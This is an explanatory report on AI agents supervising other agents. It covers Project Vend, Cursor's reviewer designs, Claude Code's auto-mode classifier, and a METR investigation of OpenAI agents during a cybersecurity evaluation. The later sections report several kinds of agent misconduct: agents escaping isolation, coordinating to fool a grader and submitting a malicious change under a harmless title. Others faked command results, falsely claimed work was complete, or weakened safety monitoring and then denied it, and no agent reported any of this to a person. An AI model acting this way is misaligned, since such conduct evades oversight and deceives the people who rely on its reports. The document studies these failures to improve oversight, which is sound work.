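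*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to restore it, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. Anything an agent has disclosed to outsiders fails the third condition. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in their least reversible class. Either classification can be reasonable, depending on what the email said. A correction may be enough if the email gave the wrong delivery date, but it won't help if the email told the current supplier that the company was leaving.

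Restoring an old copy of the shared notes can also do new damage, because it erases any edits a colleague has made since the planner's mistake. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, merging the versions instead preserved later edits to separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the system left the conflict unresolved rather than choosing a version.

It isn't always obvious how hard an action is to undo. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings of this for 536 tools that agents can use. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 with help from an AI system and agreed with the draft on 75. Sufi rated 67 of the other 73 as harder to undo than the draft had. A system that relies on such ratings should therefore lean towards asking before it acts.

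A restored agent can cause harm if it carries on working with a memory that no longer matches the world. Suppose the purchasing system orders 600 bulbs, finds an error and restores the planner to a point before the order. The planner no longer has a record of the order and may place another, leaving the company with 1,200 bulbs. Wang and colleagues cite a study of five agent frameworks in which rollback led to a double payment. The system therefore needs a log of outside effects that rollback does not erase, and the planner has to read it before acting again.

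Some newer designs avoid part of the problem by queuing outgoing actions until the checks are complete. The purchasing system could hold the order and any email to the current supplier until a reviewer has compared the price with the supplier's list. Deleting a queued order does no harm as long as the bulbs can still arrive within two weeks.

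## What has happened when agents supervised agents in real use?

Several companies have published accounts of agents that supervised other agents in real use. These accounts are more realistic than benchmarks because the agents served real customers or wrote real software, and most of their mistakes arose during the work instead of being planted for a test. They are also harder to interpret, since a company usually changes many things at once and rarely runs the same system without the supervising agents for comparison.

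### A shopkeeper with a chief executive

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because Claudius gave discounts too freely. For the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), they added an agent named Seymour Cash as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it and get its approval for financial decisions.

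The number of discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved about eight of every nine requests to treat a customer leniently. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the sale.

Anthropic doesn't give the totals behind these changes, so leniency could have cost the shop more or less than before. For example, if the shop had originally given 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, it would have lost $300. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would have lost $340.

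The shop mostly stopped having weeks with a loss as the second phase went on. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash, the chief executive. Besides Cash's arrival, Claudius got newer models, better instructions, a customer database, a web browser and a record of what it had paid for its stock. The Anthropic staff who were its customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals. Nobody ran the improved shop without a chief executive, so the sales figures can't show what Cash contributed.

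Anthropic says Cash helped so little because both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. It also suspects that training models to be helpful made the agents act more like the customers' friends than like a business. In one case, an employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were both ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

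A supervisor can also accept false information from the agent it supervises. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the shop, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, according to an account in To Vima. The reporters also produced a fake document in which the company's board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed it on to Cash, which accepted it after the two agents discussed it. The reporters deceived the agents deliberately, but an accidental error in Claudius's report could have misled Cash in the same way.

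Anthropic had more success with a fixed procedure. Its staff told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waiting times, but they were more realistic. Claudius was reviewing its own work, but it had to use outside evidence, which Cash's approval did not require.

A different supervisor might have done better. In a separate engineering post, Anthropic reports that an evaluator agent also tends to be generous towards other models' work, but that making it skeptical is much easier than making an agent critical of its own work. Andon Labs still puts a lead agent in charge of others, which handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics in businesses the company runs (Fortune, 2026).

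### Why Cursor removed its reviewers

In January 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor described a project in which hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents first worked as equals and claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided difficult tasks.

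Cursor then divided the roles. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and at the end of each cycle a judge decided whether the work should continue. An earlier version also had an integrator, which checked the quality of the workers' code and resolved conflicts between their changes. Cursor removed the integrator because every change had to pass through it, which slowed the work. The system later peaked at about 1,000 changes an hour, so a single integrator would have had about 3.6 seconds for each change.

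Cursor also tried requiring every change to be completely correct before it was added to the shared code. One small error could then stop the whole system, as many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor decided to tolerate some errors, and recommends a final round of repairs before release. Lin describes the error rate as "small and constant" but gives no figure.

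The judge was also removed, because the agents seemed reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do. The lead agent in the simplified system then began to claim that work was complete when it wasn't. Lin attributes this to giving it too many jobs at once, including reviewing code and deciding when to stop. Removing the judge may also have contributed, since it left the lead agent to assess its own progress.

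In the next design, planners no longer wrote code, and each worker sent its planner a report of what it had done, including any concerns or departures from the task. Workers could use these reports to raise problems, such as an impossible task, but they had no information about the larger project, so they would have trouble recognising a sensible-looking task that didn't serve the user's goal.

### Cursor adds reviewers again

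In January 2026, Lin wrote that Cursor's workers could handle conflicting changes themselves. By July, Cursor was using a neutral agent to settle these conflicts. Lin says in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that workers are bad at it and tend to either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

Cursor brought back review, this time with several reviewers. Some saw a worker's full record, some only its output, and some only the shared code. Cursor also tried different models as reviewers. Lin reports that no single kind of review caught everything, but that combining reviewers with different weaknesses worked well and cost much less than the work they checked.

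To compare the old and new systems, Cursor had both rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Both systems used the same models and had the same time limit. Cursor graded the results with tests the agents never saw.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed after four hours, across four model combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Conflicting changes, Grok 4.5 | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
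| Code in the finished database engine, Fable 5 with Composer 2.5 | 64,305 lines | 9,908 lines |

(Cursor paused the old system's Grok 4.5 run before the two-hour mark because it was getting out of control.)

This is a better comparison than most companies publish, but it doesn't isolate the effect of review, because the new system also had its own version-control software, shared design documents, a way to split up oversized files, and rules to stop two planners from making the same decision separately. Lin only suspects that review was a major reason for the sustained quality. Running the new system once without the reviewers would have been a much stronger test.

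### A compiler checked by tests

Anthropic's compiler project relied on tests to guide the work. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into a program a computer can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote one without active human intervention. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux 6.9 operating system kernel for three types of processor. It could also compile many other open-source projects, according to InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026).

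Tests suit this task because a compiler's output either behaves correctly or doesn't. But *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*, Second Brain's notes on the project, says the method works only if the tests and the system that runs them are nearly perfect. If a test is wrong, agents can spend a long time satisfying it without improving the compiler.

Tests of behaviour also leave out much of what makes software easy to maintain. Chris Lattner, a compiler expert who reviewed the code, was generally impressed. But in points quoted in *22nd February 2026* (Willison, 2026), he argues that design and stewardship matter more as AI takes over writing code. One successful project can't show how much the tests contributed compared with the model's own skill, and most office tasks have no comparable set of tests.

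### Approving an agent's actions

As companies use more agents, people struggle to review all the work. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says that its largest enterprise customers' use of Devin grew about eightfold in six months and that managing, planning and reviewing became bottlenecks. Some users wrote scripts that let Devin agents manage other Devin agents.

Anthropic has published figures on an automatic reviewer in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who see many of these requests stop reading them closely. In auto mode, a model called a classifier judges each action instead of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

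All the figures below come from Anthropic's own tests. Hyrax reports the comparison with people, and BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports the other three results.

| What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Human testers, 1,053 dangerous commands | Blocked 143 (13.6%) |
| Classifier, the same commands | Blocked 937 (89%) |
| Classifier, 10,000 real requests inside Anthropic | 0.4% false alarms |
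| Classifier, 52 actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed 17% |
| Classifier, 1,000 artificial data-leak tasks | Missed 5.7% |

The first two rows can be compared directly because they cover the same commands. The shop and the coding projects have no such comparison. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed steady. A tired person who clicks "approve" is therefore a weak standard for judging the classifier. Resilient Cyber quotes Anthropic's warning that auto mode does not replace careful human review of critical systems.

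The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

If 10 of 10,000 requests were dangerous and the classifier caught 83% of them, it would block about 8 dangerous requests and 40 safe ones. Those 40 unnecessary interruptions would still be far fewer than the 10,000 interruptions if every request needed approval.

People may be more useful for reviewing plans than permission requests. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's data from everyday use, users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. This suggests they read plans more carefully, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

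These figures cover harmful actions, not ordinary bad decisions. The classifier might label an order for overpriced light bulbs as safe, so its 89% is not a recall rate for mistakes in general.

### A message board that nobody had approved

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning.

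This was deliberate misbehaviour in a test, and nobody had assigned the agents to review each other. But they could read, question and block each other's plans, so the records show what the other agents did when they could intervene.

Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. One of them posted a request for help on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted there, and about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July. Some became coordinators that assigned work to other agents. The busiest coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their assignments on to others.

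The agents had found a way to produce the right answers without solving their tasks, but they concluded from a paper about the benchmark that a grader would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to fool the grader. Most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn more about the grader.

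Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Participation rose quickly from about 20% once one agent showed that a method worked. About 700 agents took part in total. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and these percentages cover only those that used the message board, so they don't show how likely a randomly chosen agent was to join.

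The agents did correct each other on some practical questions. When one predicted the time of the next wave of system restarts from very little evidence, others quickly showed that it was wrong. After an agent tried a risky experiment and stopped responding, its peers warned everyone not to repeat it. In both cases, the agents could soon check the claim against what happened, but they had much less evidence about the grader.

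### Few objections and no reports

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found one that refused to take part and another that continued but limited what it would do. A third also continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

In one case, peer review stopped an agent from emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access. The agent had asked the others for consent or a veto, and one vetoed the plan because it considered the email a form of social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. In another case, an agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object to a riskier proposal, then went ahead when nobody had answered.

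No agent in the records reported the activity to a person. A search of all the records found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it but didn't look for one. Some posted warnings on the message board instead, where the other agents were often taking part in the same activity. Developers could give agents a clear way to contact a person outside the group, but this incident can't show whether agents would use it. It also can't show how many would have joined the attack without the message board, because the investigators had no comparable group of agents working alone.

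### Reviewing the agents afterwards

The records weren't fully reliable, because agents had faked the result of a command in at least 96 of them, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. An agent's own account also needs checking. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

Three people could not have read all the material in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. One reviewing agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

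The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. One described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding title, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it suggested that the first reviewer might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.
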